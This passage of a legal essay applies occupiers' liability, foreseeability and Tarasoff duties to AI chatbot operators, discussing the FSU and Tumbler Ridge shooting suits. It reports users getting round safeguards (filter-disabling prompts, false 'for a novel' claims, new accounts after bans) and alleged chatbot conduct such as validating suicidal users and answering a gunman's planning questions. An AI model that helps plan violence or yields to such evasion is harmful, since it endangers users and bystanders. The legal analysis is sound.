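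How much the operator can see also depends on what it has agreed not to keep. In 2025 OpenAI by default stored API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers could arrange for "zero data retention", under which it stored neither. Anthropic offered a similar arrangement but kept the results from its safety classifiers. A hospital has good reasons to want this, but an operator that agrees to it can no longer look back over a month of conversations, so more of the responsibility for spotting a patient's decline passes to the hospital. A landlord who promises never to enter a flat remains responsible for the boiler in the basement. Similarly, an operator with zero retention has less to do but is still an occupier, because it runs the model and can stop a dangerous answer as it appears.

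API contracts commonly make the customer responsible for its own users. Such a clause can settle which company ultimately pays, but the user never agreed to it. The 1957 Act deals with the same problem on land. If a contract obliges an occupier to admit people who are not parties to it, the contract cannot reduce the care the occupier owes them. The Act covers premises and structures, including vehicles and aircraft, so it does not apply directly to a chatbot. An American judge would probably reach the same result from the ordinary rule that a contract cannot waive the rights of someone who is not a party to it.

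### Who answers in the reseller case

Both the operator and the reseller are best treated as occupiers. The reseller would compare itself to the absent estate agent, who only opened the door, but it looks more like an agent who is showing the house in person. Every request passed through its system, it held the customer's account and payment details, and it could have cut him off at any moment. The operator is responsible for what the model wrote, since only the operator could have changed the model or run a classifier inside its own service. The reseller is responsible for failing to identify the customer or remove him.

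Under Lord Denning's approach, if both occupiers failed in their duty, the injured person could recover from either, and whichever paid could claim a contribution from the other. The operator's share should be larger if it accepted traffic without any way to tell customers apart. Since 2025 OpenAI has encouraged its API customers to attach a coded identifier for each end user, which shows that an operator can at least ask for one.

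Product liability can reach every commercial seller in a chain without this sorting, but in negligence the accounting firm has to prove what each company did wrong. The firm also still has the problem that it never used the service and lost only money.

### Invitees, licensees and trespassers

Once a court had identified the occupier, it traditionally classified the injured person as an invitee, a licensee or a trespasser. An invitee, such as a shopper, is there on the occupier's business or as a member of the public whom the occupier has invited in. The occupier must take reasonable care to keep the property safe for invitees, which includes looking for dangers. A licensee, such as a dinner guest, has permission to be there but no business purpose. The occupier generally has no duty to make the property safer for licensees, but most courts require it to warn them of hidden dangers it knows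 about. A trespasser has no permission, and the occupier's basic duty is only to avoid injuring him deliberately or recklessly.

Many states still distinguish between invitees, licensees and trespassers. The law professor Cupp reports a count from a 2009 draft of the Restatement, in which 24 states kept all three classes, 15 had merged invitees with licensees but still did not require reasonable care toward trespassers, and nine had adopted a single duty of reasonable care to everybody.

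These categories matter less to a chatbot's operator than this count suggests, because they mainly concern the condition of the property. Even when California still used them, its judges required reasonable care towards licensees in "active operations". After a youth drowned at a party, one court held that the hosts could be liable for how they ran a gathering of many young guests beside a pool they knew to be dangerous, though not for the pool itself. Older Restatements gave similar protection to trespassers the occupier knew about, as the Duke law professor Christie explains in *A Comment on Restatement Third of Torts’ Proposed Treatment of the Liability*. If a chatbot's answer is the operator's own activity, as the previous section argued, the operator owes reasonable care to a licensee and often to a known trespasser too.

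### Rowland and the reaction to it

In 1963, James Rowland was visiting Nancy Christian's apartment when the porcelain handle of a tap broke in his hand, severing tendons and a nerve. Christian had known for weeks that the handle was cracked and had asked her landlord to replace it, but she had not warned Rowland. The traditional rule was against him because he was only a social guest.

The California Supreme Court abandoned the classes in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). The judges thought the classes reflected a society dominated by landowners, and that courts had stretched the exceptions to avoid unjust results. "A man's life or limb does not become less worthy of protection", they wrote, because he came without permission or without a business purpose. Property owners in California now owe reasonable care to everyone who enters, unless clear reasons of public policy justify an exception.

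A judge considers policy factors only at the second stage under *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*. These factors are how foreseeable and how certain the injury was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, how blameworthy that conduct was, whether liability would prevent future harm, what burden a duty would impose, and whether insurance is available. A person's status can still affect whether the owner should have expected them, but it no longer decides the case.

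Many Californians disliked that this allowed criminals to sue. In *Calvillo-Silva v. Home Grocery* (1998), the California Supreme Court described two cases that had angered legislators. A young man who fell through a skylight on a school roof, apparently while trying to take the floodlights, settled for $260,000 plus $1,200 a month for life. A motorcycle thief who hit a pothole in a farmer's field received nearly $500,000 from the farmer. In 1985 the legislature passed section 847 of the Civil Code, which protects the owner of real property from a negligence claim by someone injured there during or after committing one of 25 felonies. The protection applies only if the injured person's part in the crime caused the injury and a criminal court convicted that person. The owner remains liable for wilful, wanton or criminal conduct.

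Section 847 would rarely help an operator. Its list of felonies, which FindLaw reproduces, includes murder, arson, burglary and grand theft but no computer crime, and a chatbot is not real property. A user who tricks a model into giving a dangerous answer has usually committed no felony.

The American Law Institute followed California's compromise in section 52 of the Restatement (Third). An occupier owes reasonable care to everybody except a "flagrant" trespasser. The occupier must not injure a flagrant trespasser intentionally, wilfully or wantonly, and must take reasonable care of him if he appears to be in danger and unable to protect himself. Cupp defends the vague word "flagrant" because it lets judges follow the public's strong feeling that a burglar who sues the householder should lose. Christie objects that nobody can tell whom it covers. It is unclear, for example, whether a commuter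 is flagrant if he keeps running across a forbidden field to catch his train, or whether a landowner could make every trespasser flagrant by putting up a sufficiently dramatic notice.

Operators already have such a notice in their terms of service. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine suit, the company argued, among other things, that Adam had broken rules against use by minors without parental consent and against use for self-harm. If breaking a rule like that made a user a trespasser, the people most likely to be hurt would lose much of their protection because of a document hardly anyone reads. The operator would also have kept serving them, which a landowner who wanted them gone would not do. Terms of service are fair evidence of what an operator permitted, but a court should give them little weight if the operator could see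 the breaches and did nothing.

### The English Acts

England abolished the distinction between invitees and licensees in 1957. Occupiers now owe all lawful visitors the same "common duty of care", which is to take reasonable care that visitors will be reasonably safe in using the premises for the purposes for which the occupier admitted them. Permission to use premises for one purpose may not cover another. Estates Gazette quotes Lord Justice Scrutton's remark that inviting someone to use the stairs is not inviting him to slide down the banisters.

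A separate statute, the *Occupiers' Liability Act 1984*, covers trespassers. An occupier owes them reasonable care only if it knows or has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger exists, knows or has reasonable grounds to believe that the person is near the danger or may come near it, and could reasonably be expected to offer some protection against the risk. The duty covers mental as well as physical injury but not damage to property, and a suitable warning can sometimes satisfy it. These conditions suit an operator rather well because they depend on what it knows about a particular danger and a particular person, and its logs may record both.

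### Classifying the users

A paying user is an invitee in every state that still uses the term. So is a free user, who is like a shopper who browses without buying.

An end user of another company's app can be the operator's visitor, though the operator might argue otherwise because the user has dealt only with the app company. Mr Wheat had not dealt with the brewery either. His wife had arranged the holiday with Mrs Richardson, and the brewery still owed him a duty because it had allowed Mrs Richardson to take guests. An operator that sells a hospital access to its service knows that patients will use it and earns money each time they do, which is enough to make them the operator's invitees as well as the hospital's.

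A user who defeats the safeguards has exceeded his permission to be there, like a guest invited to use the stairs who slides down the banisters. How far he has exceeded it should depend on what he did. Someone who works through a series of prompts designed to disable the filters, gets instructions for an explosive and blows off his hand is plausibly a flagrant trespasser. A depressed woman who falsely says that her question is for a novel is telling the kind of lie that people in her state often tell, and an operator should expect it. If the chatbot itself suggested the novel, it is hard to call her a trespasser.

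A banned user who opens a new account is plainly a trespasser. His status would matter if he sued, but in the banned-user case the plaintiff is the stranger he attacked, and his trespass does not weaken her position. It may even help her, because the ban proves that the operator had recognised him as dangerous. Christie notes a similar effect in the rules on land. Repeated trespassing looks more flagrant, but it also makes the trespasser's next visit easier to predict, and eventually an owner who ignores a hidden danger on his usual route begins to look reckless.

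The 15-year-old in the underage case is harder to classify. She got permission by lying about her age, and the operator will argue that this makes the permission worthless, but courts have been less strict. In *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1995), a federal appeals court held that television testers who posed as patients to film inside an eye clinic were not trespassers, although the clinic would have turned them away had it known. Much also depends on whom the service was meant for. In 2025 OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, while Anthropic required its consumer users to be 18. A 15-year-old who skips the parental permission is still the kind of person OpenAI's service is meant for, so she has a stronger claim to be an invitee there than on Anthropic's.

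### Attractive nuisance

If a court did call her a trespasser, her lawyers could rely on *attractive nuisance*, a doctrine that protects trespassing children from dangers they are too young to understand. It grew out of nineteenth-century suits against railway companies by children hurt on railway property. In the more recent *Crawford v Pacific Western*, parents accepted that their son had trespassed in a fenced area but argued that the owner still owed him reasonable care.

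The usual version is section 339 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the previous edition, which the Supreme Court of Ohio (2001) adopted. It makes an occupier liable for physical harm to a trespassing child from an artificial condition on the land if five things are true:

- The occupier knows or has reason to know that children are likely to trespass there.
- It knows or has reason to know of the condition, and should realise that it poses an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury to them.
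- The children, because of their youth, do not discover the condition or realise the risk.
- Keeping the condition has little value, and removing the danger would cost little, compared with the risk to children.
- The occupier fails to take reasonable care to remove the danger or otherwise protect them.

The girl could probably prove the first element easily, since any consumer chatbot that is good at homework attracts teenagers. Eleven flagged messages would help her prove the second. For the fourth, a court should weigh the usefulness of the dangerous feature rather than of the whole service. A chatbot is very useful, but its tendency to agree with a distressed child is not, and having someone read repeated self-harm flags is a small burden compared with a serious injury. The fifth element is met if nobody read those flags.

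The third element is the hardest for her to meet. Courts have mostly applied the doctrine to children of twelve or younger, and the California Supreme Court explained in 1959 that it does not cover dangers that children fully understand. A girl of 15 knows that cutting herself is dangerous. Her lawyers would have to describe the risk instead as a friendly program, available at any hour, weakening her resistance over four months. Many adults do not recognise that danger when they face it, so a jury could well accept that a teenager did not.

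The operator could also argue that section 339 covers things like pools and machinery, and that a conversation is not a condition on land. It would be right about most of the chatbot's replies, but the argument is weaker for features that existed before the girl arrived, such as a default personality that tries to please. Putnam and Martin think attractive nuisance would work well in virtual worlds, where the builders design the attraction deliberately, and this supports applying it to chatbots too. Section 339 is not the girl's only route, however. Once the operator's classifier had flagged her repeatedly, she was at least a known trespasser, and the operator owed her reasonable care in its activities. Even a flagrant trespasser is entitled to care when she appears to be in danger and unable to protect herself.

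### Where the classes still change the result

The plaintiffs in the coordinated California proceeding do not need to show which class they belong to. But in Florida, where other suits against chatbot companies are pending, the state Supreme Court refused in 1973 to impose a duty of reasonable care towards trespassers, reasoning that an owner should not have to look out for somebody who "isn't supposed to be there" and whom he does not know about. Even this rule fits chatbot operators badly, because they usually know that an account is active and may know a good deal about its user.

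The visitor's class changes the result most clearly when a court treats the fault as a condition of the service and refuses to call the user an invitee. If the model's mistakes about painkillers in the medicine case counted as such a condition, an invitee could win by showing that reasonable testing would have found them. A licensee would generally have to show that the operator actually knew of them, and a trespasser would have to show something close to recklessness.

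The remaining effect of a user's status is on whether a judge or a jury decides the case. Christie points out that when a trespasser is owed no duty of reasonable care, a judge can end the case before trial, whereas a general duty sends many of the same disputes to a jury after a longer inquiry into the facts. In that inquiry, an operator would have to hand over classifier scores, internal test results and the plaintiff's conversations. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to argue that a user broke the terms of service, even in a state where they expect to lose that point at trial.

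## When harm is foreseeable

In September 2026 OpenAI told a Florida federal court that it could not have known what the gunman at Florida State University was planning. The strength of that defense depends on which part of a negligence claim is at issue. Courts consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, whether the defendant took reasonable care, and whether the injury falls within the risk that made the conduct careless, and they require a different degree of foreseeability for each.

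In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), the California Supreme Court explained that a judge deciding whether a duty exists considers whether the general kind of carelessness involved is likely enough to cause the general kind of harm that occurred, not whether this defendant could have foreseen this plaintiff's injury. In the medicine case, the judge would need to know only that people act on the doses a chatbot gives them and that too much of a painkiller can be dangerous.

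To decide whether the company breached its duty, the jury considers what that particular company should have expected at the time. Internal tests showing that the model overstated doses would matter a great deal, and so would the number of people asking about doses.

Foreseeability also limits liability. Overstating the dose of a painkiller is careless because it can cause liver failure, so liver failure falls within the risk. If the man had instead tripped on the way to fetch the extra tablets and broken his wrist, the bad answer would have been one cause of the fall, but the operator would not be liable for the injury.

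Florida's Supreme Court separated foreseeability in duty from foreseeability in causation in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), in which a worker's trenching machine hit a live cable in ground that the utility had marked as safe. For duty, it was enough that the utility's conduct had created a general "zone of risk". Whether the utility could have foreseen the specific injury was a matter of causation, which juries usually decide. The Restatement (Third) would remove foreseeability from the decision on duty, and the supreme courts of Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska have accepted that view. In those states, an operator could seldom end a case early by arguing that it could not have foreseen the harm.

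### Four tests for crimes on premises

Foreseeability is hard to apply to crime because crime can happen almost anywhere. When a customer sues a shop over an attack, many judges therefore look at the history of that property before finding that the shop owed a duty. The Tennessee Supreme Court grouped the courts' approaches into four in *McClung v. Delta Square* (1996), a suit over the murder of a woman abducted from a shopping-centre car park.

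Under the *specific imminent harm* test, an owner owes a duty only if it knows that someone is about to attack a customer. Few courts still use this test, because it gives owners no reason to take precautions in advance. Under the *prior similar incidents* test, an owner owes a duty if earlier crimes on or near the property should have alerted it to the risk. Courts differ on how similar and how recent those crimes must be.

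The *totality of the circumstances* test lets the judge consider everything that bears on the danger, including minor crimes, the lighting, the layout and the type of business. Critics object that almost any shop with a car park could then owe a duty. Under the *balancing* test, the judge weighs the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of the precaution the plaintiff says was missing, so a plaintiff who demands an expensive precaution needs stronger evidence of danger.

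The Tennessee court adopted a balancing test and let the case continue, since police had recorded about 164 incidents on or near the car park in 17 months. Louisiana's highest court also adopted a balancing test in *Posecai v. Wal-Mart* (1999), where a robber had taken a shopper's jewellery in a car park. It found no duty to post a guard because the property had seen only three comparable crimes in six and a half years.

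California's version is useful for software, where precautions can range from a line in a system prompt to a large team of reviewers. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza* (1993), the state's Supreme Court said that landlords rarely, if ever, have a duty to hire guards without evidence of similar crimes. But in *Delgado v. Trax Bar & Grill* (2005), a bouncer had seen that a group of customers was about to attack another man. The court held that the bar had to take simple steps to keep them apart, although the bar's history did not justify requiring it to hire guards.

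### Timberwalk and Clohesy

Texas set out the best-known list of factors for judging earlier crimes in *Timberwalk Apartments v. Cain* (1998). An intruder had raped Tammy Cain in her apartment. The state's Supreme Court held that the owner had owed her no duty to prevent the attack, because the complex had seen no violent crime in ten years. The court's five factors translate into records that a hosted service would usually hold:

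| Factor | What a Texas court considers | Evidence an operator might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Whether earlier crimes happened on or near the property | Earlier harm involving the same account, app or model |
| Recency | How long ago they happened | Dates of flags, complaints and model releases |
| Frequency | How often they happened | Flagged accounts per million users; error rates in tests |
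| Similarity | How closely they resembled the crime in the suit | Classifier categories, reviewers' notes and the earlier conversations |
| Publicity | Whether the owner knew or should have heard of them | User reports, lawsuits, news stories and incident databases |

Frequency needs the most adjustment, and the rate of incidents is a fairer measure than the number. A block of flats has a few hundred residents, while a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, so almost every kind of disaster will have happened to some of them. A court that counted incidents would find nearly everything foreseeable for a large operator and very little for a small one running the same model.

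Proximity is also hard to apply, because a chatbot has no physical surroundings. The closest equivalent is probably another service running the same model. A rival's different model is a weaker comparison, although its failures still show what can go wrong when a chatbot agrees too readily with a distressed person.

In *Clohesy v. Food Circus* (1997), New Jersey's Supreme Court had already held that a crime can be foreseeable without earlier similar crimes. A man abducted a 79-year-old shopper, Kathleen Dalton, from a supermarket car park and murdered her. About 60 criminal incidents, mostly thefts, had occurred on or near the property in two and a half years. The court considered all the circumstances, including the absence of any security in the car park, and held that the supermarket owed her a duty. It did not want a rule under which the first victim would lose automatically while later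 victims could go to a jury.

That objection is especially strong for AI models because operators replace them often. If courts ignored incidents involving earlier versions, the first victim of each new version could have no claim. Timberwalk's requirement is easier for operators to plan around, but a court that applied it should at least count incidents involving the previous version, unless the operator had fixed the fault.

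### What makes an operator know

An occupier has *actual notice* of a danger if someone in the business knew about it, and *constructive notice* if a reasonable inspection would have found it. An occupier that owes a duty to inspect therefore gains little by not looking. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a customer slipped on spilled milk, and nobody knew how long it had been on the floor. The store had no inspection records, and its staff might not have checked the aisle for as long as two hours. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could infer from these facts that the milk had been there long enough for careful staff to find it.

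Storing a conversation does not give an operator actual notice of its contents. The Texas court said in *Timberwalk* that a landlord need not regularly check police records, but an operator's logs are its own records, and software can search them easily. The logs are more like a shop's security footage. If nobody watched the recording, the shop did not actually know about a puddle on its floor, but footage showing the puddle there for an hour is good evidence that the shop should have known.

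A classifier flag is stronger evidence of notice than an unread log, since the operator built the classifier to find that kind of message. One flag from a classifier that often raises false alarms may prove little, but the eleven flags in the underage case should be enough for constructive notice, even if no employee read them. Once an employee reads a message, the operator has actual notice of what it contains.

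User reports can be better still, because a frightened relative may supply a name, a history and a reason for fear that are missing from the chat. A complaint can give the operator notice even if it is partly wrong, much as a tenant who reports a loose stair alerts the landlord even if she blames the wrong person for it.

Developers also publish evidence of their models' faults in system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what problems they found. If a card reports that the model sometimes gives unsafe medical advice, the developer has actual notice of that fault, and a company hosting the model should at least have read the card. This may tempt developers to publish less, but constructive notice limits the benefit, because a company that skipped reasonable tests would be responsible for the faults those tests would have revealed.

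In her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), Elizabeth Mall, a bystander injured in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State, quotes OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. She also quotes its description of a small team that reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others and can refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI published these statements in August 2025, four months after the shooting. They would be strong evidence in a suit over a later injury, but Mall still has to show that the company knew of the weakness by April.

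Incident databases mainly help to prove that a risk was publicly known. The OECD's *ChatGPT Used to Plan and Execute Florida State University Shooting* (2026), an entry in its public AI incident monitor, describes the attack in an AI-generated summary. The entry is poor evidence of what ChatGPT contributed, but after its publication an operator could hardly say that nobody had warned of such a risk. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI disregarded more direct warnings, made repeatedly by experts inside and outside the company. If the state proves this, those warnings would have given OpenAI actual notice of whatever dangers they described.

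### Some users and this user

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. An operator with this estimate knows that it must design its service with suicidal users in mind, but it cannot tell from the estimate which of them will come to harm.

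In premises law, either general knowledge of this sort or knowledge about an individual can make harm foreseeable. In *Stevens v. Jefferson* (1983), the Florida Supreme Court held that a bar could foresee violence if it knew that a particular customer was dangerous, or if it knew from experience that its customers were likely to become disorderly. In *Del Lago Partners v. Smith* (2010), the Texas Supreme Court found a duty based on events involving particular people. Staff at a resort bar had watched two groups threaten and shove each other for about 90 minutes before a brawl. The court did not need the Timberwalk factors, because the bar knew that a fight was coming and had time to stop it.

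General knowledge of a risk supports precautions that apply to everybody, such as testing answers about doses, setting classifier thresholds, and making safeguards last through long conversations. If an operator has knowledge about a particular user, it can justify acting against that user by reading the account, closing it, or refusing a new account on the same phone. Banning lonely students because a small share of them become violent would be hard to justify and would wrong many harmless people.

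However, general knowledge of a risk can lead to knowledge of a specific threat. A bar that knows its customers often fight has a reason to have someone watch the room, and that person may then notice a customer about to throw a punch. Similarly, knowing that some users plan violence can require an operator to look for them, even though it does not yet justify action against anyone in particular.

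Plaintiffs tend to argue that harm was foreseeable both from what the operator knew about a particular user and from the general risks of its service. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes the suit over Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, as alleging that OpenAI accumulated extensive data about his suicidal thoughts while still validating them. His parents also allege that it failed to warn users generally about psychological dependency. A woman suing OpenAI over a stalker relies more on individual knowledge. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes her claim that the company owed a duty of care when deciding whether to "provide, restore, or continue access" for users it knew or should have known were dangerous.

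### The Florida State University suit

On 17 April 2025, Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, killed two people at Florida State University and injured others. Vandana Joshi, the widow of victim Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Mall sued in July, and another survivor sued in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

Joshi alleges that Ikner told ChatGPT over several months that he was lonely and depressed, and that he repeatedly asked it about suicide. In the month before the attack they discussed Columbine, Virginia Tech and a 2014 shooting at his university. He uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns, and the chatbot identified them and explained how to use them. He asked how many deaths would bring national attention, and it told him that three or more was often enough. He asked when the student union was busiest,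 and it said weekday lunchtimes. On the day of the attack he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at FSU, and then what would happen to the shooter.

She argues that OpenAI should have recognised the danger from these messages taken together, and that its system neither connected them nor sent them to a person for review. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) replies that most people who contemplate suicide do not become mass shooters, and that a student afraid of school shootings might ask what would happen after one. Orlando Weekly reports that the log contained more than 13,000 messages dating back to March 2024, so the alarming ones are easier to pick out in hindsight.

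That reply is persuasive about most of the messages individually. It is much weaker when the same suicidal student asks about school shootings, how to operate particular guns, the death toll needed for publicity and the busiest time at a building on his campus. Joshi also points out that ChatGPT had a memory feature and used it to recall that Ikner had become a Christian. OpenAI could answer that remembering a personal detail is much easier than recognising a plan, but the feature makes it harder to argue that each question had to be judged separately.

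Her claim about earlier incidents is weaker. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* quotes her as saying that OpenAI knew this would happen because "It's happened before". The three well-known lawsuits over deaths that Ayanian describes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* all date from August to December 2025, after the shooting. A better example is the January 2025 explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel, where a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck. Police said within days that he had used ChatGPT in his planning. The incident was recent and widely publicised, but one incident is weak evidence of how often such harm occurs.

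Besides denying any duty to warn, OpenAI argues in its September motion that it had no way of knowing Ikner's plans, according to Law360. This is a good answer to the allegation that somebody should have singled him out, at least if no employee had seen his messages, but a weaker one to the allegation that OpenAI designed a chatbot that would help a person plan an attack. Joshi would argue under *McCain* that this design created a general zone of risk, so OpenAI did not need to know about Ikner in particular. How much foresight she has to prove could therefore depend on whether the court treats the suit as a complaint about the chatbot's conduct or about a failure to stop a criminal.

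Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has opposed the motion, including its free-speech argument. The motion still appears to be pending.

### The medicine case under the four tests

Judges devised the four tests for attacks by outsiders, but no outsider harmed the man with the bad back, so ordinary foreseeability should govern his claim. He would easily satisfy it. Some courts might still rely on the premises cases if they treated the model's error as a condition of the service.

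The user would lose under the specific imminent harm test because no employee saw his question before the answer reached him. This result is strange because a pharmacist who gave the same answer across a counter would know whom she was endangering, and the operator would escape liability only because it had automated the conversation.

Prior similar incidents would probably help a plaintiff injured by an inflated dose, depending on their dates. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed for a pastor who says bad advice delayed his treatment, alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known of the risks to vulnerable users who relied on ChatGPT for medical information. Florida's suit also alleges dangerous medical advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). For an injury in late 2026, both suits are useful evidence of publicity, but advice to put off care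 is not very similar to an inflated dose. Complaints or test results about wrong doses would be much better evidence.

He should win under the totality test, since a service that answers medical questions confidently invites people to rely on it. Balancing would also favour him, because the possible harm is death and the precaution could be as simple as checking the answer against the maximum dose on the packet.

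### The banned-user case under the four tests

The Tumbler Ridge litigation is close to the banned-user case. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) recounts that OpenAI flagged and banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed telling the police, but the company decided against it. She killed eight people the following February. The parties' dispute over her chats from autumn 2025 shows that she kept using ChatGPT after the ban.

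According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says in its defense that ChatGPT refused her requests over 1,800 times and suggested over 500 times that she seek professional help. These figures are good evidence that the safeguards often worked. They help OpenAI less on the question of notice, because the refusals gave it many chances to look at her account, even if some had nothing to do with violence.

In the invented case, the stranger would probably fail the specific imminent harm test. About six weeks passed between the ban and the attack, and nothing suggests that the man named a victim or a date. The Timberwalk factors are mixed. His violent messages were recent and a reviewer had read them, but they were words rather than attacks, and the attack happened elsewhere. A Texas judge might well find no duty unless the operator knew that other users it had banned for similar messages had gone on to hurt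 people.

The totality test is more favourable to her, because the judge could consider the ban, the messages and the second account on the same phone together. Even then, a ban does not mean the operator predicted violence, since operators close accounts for breaking rules and most of the people they remove will never attack anyone.

Under balancing, the outcome depends on which precaution she says was missing. Having people read every new user's conversations would be very expensive and intrusive, so she would need strong evidence of danger. Recognising a banned phone at sign-up costs little, so she would need much less evidence. But that precaution helps her only if the second account contributed to the attack. Keeping him out might have made a difference if he used the account to plan the attack, but not if he used it only to write job applications.

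## Duties to people who never used the service

Foreseeing an attack does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. Under section 315 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a defendant has no duty to control another person's conduct to stop him from hurting someone, unless the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. The stranger in the banned-user case never dealt with the operator, so she cannot claim such a relationship for herself, as a chatbot user can by comparing herself to a hotel guest. She has to show either that the operator had a special relationship with the man who attacked her or that the operator's own conduct made the attack more likely.

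### Tarasoff and the dangerous patient

The leading case on duties that arise from a relationship with a dangerous person is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In the summer of 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist at the university hospital that he meant to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, but they found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her that October.

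The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. The therapist's relationship with the patient was enough to create this duty, even though the victim, Tarasoff, had never been to the hospital. The duty overrode confidentiality, because "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". The court found that the campus police, who had known about the threat and briefly held the patient, had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with either of them.

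An operator whose staff have read a violent conversation knows roughly what the psychologist and the officers knew, but it is not obvious which of them the operator resembles. Section 41 of the Restatement (Third) lists parents of dependent children, custodians of people in custody, employers whose jobs help employees do harm, and mental-health professionals. Courts can add to the list, but everyone on it either has real power over the dangerous person or has taken professional responsibility for him. An operator can close an account, but it cannot have the user examined or committed. A company that sold its chatbot as a therapist would struggle to deny that it resembles a mental-health professional, but the comparison is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot that one user treats as a therapist.

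Plaintiffs also face the requirement of an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a teenager who had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood if he got out, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because he had threatened no particular child and a general warning to the police or local parents would have done little good. California's legislature later limited the therapist's duty to serious threats of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it, and four that do neither.

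### Tumbler Ridge

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits want a federal court in San Francisco to impose a similar duty on OpenAI. They allege that after the company's systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, its investigators read the conversations, concluded that they posed a credible threat to real people, and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In September 2026, thirty people who had been at the school also alleged that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, had overruled the investigators.

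Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies this, saying that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. The plaintiffs made the allegation "on information and belief", meaning that they expect to prove it but do not know it first-hand. Under *Tarasoff*, who overruled the investigators matters less than whether they concluded there was a danger, since a therapist's duty begins when he recognises the danger. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province also alleges that company leaders rejected a staff recommendation to tell the police. OpenAI's position at the time was that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a report, which Lior describes as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

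Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI, in the motion to dismiss that became public in December, denies having the "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" that arises when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. OpenAI was not treating Van Rootselaar, and the plaintiffs may be unable to identify anyone she had threatened. *Thompson* makes the second objection a serious one in California. The plaintiffs' best reply is that they fault OpenAI for not telling the police, rather than for not warning each pupil, and the police could have visited her without knowing whom she meant to attack. But police had spoken to Poddar too, and let him go, so the plaintiffs would also have to persuade a jury that a visit would probably have changed what happened eight months later.

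OpenAI also disputes that its updates in autumn 2025 made violent material easier for her to get. It told the court that she had complained about the newer versions and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. This is useful evidence against the claim that ChatGPT kept helping her until the end. It does not rebut the claim about June, because a report to the police could have mattered whichever software she used later.

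Van Rootselaar's second account gives the plaintiffs another argument. OpenAI says it learned of the account only after the attack. Lawyers suing on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar gravely injured, allege that the ban was easy to get around by following OpenAI's own published guidance, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). If they can prove that the guidance helped a banned user return, they can fault the company for something it did as well as something it failed to do.

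American privacy law would not have been much of an obstacle to a report, unless OpenAI honestly thought that there was no emergency, though the company might say that it kept quiet to respect its user's privacy. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting when certain companies may disclose their customers' messages, applies to ChatGPT. Even where the Act does apply, it lets a company tell a government agency about an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI has been reluctant to release the chats since the attack, and British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that it had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). On 3 December 2026 Judge Corley refused to keep the chats quoted in the court papers secret.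 *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reports that she ordered most redactions removed, though the parties still have to settle what happens to the complete logs.

A Canadian court may end up deciding the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. In September OpenAI argued that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Canadian judges would probably find Canadian cases about alcohol more useful than *Tarasoff*. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a teenager whom a drunk guest injured on the road. The court distinguished bars, which do owe a duty to other road users, partly because they profit from selling alcohol and can monitor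 how much their customers drink. An operator profits from its users and can monitor what they type, so it looks more like a bar, at least if its service contributed to the danger as alcohol does.

### Websites that knew of a danger

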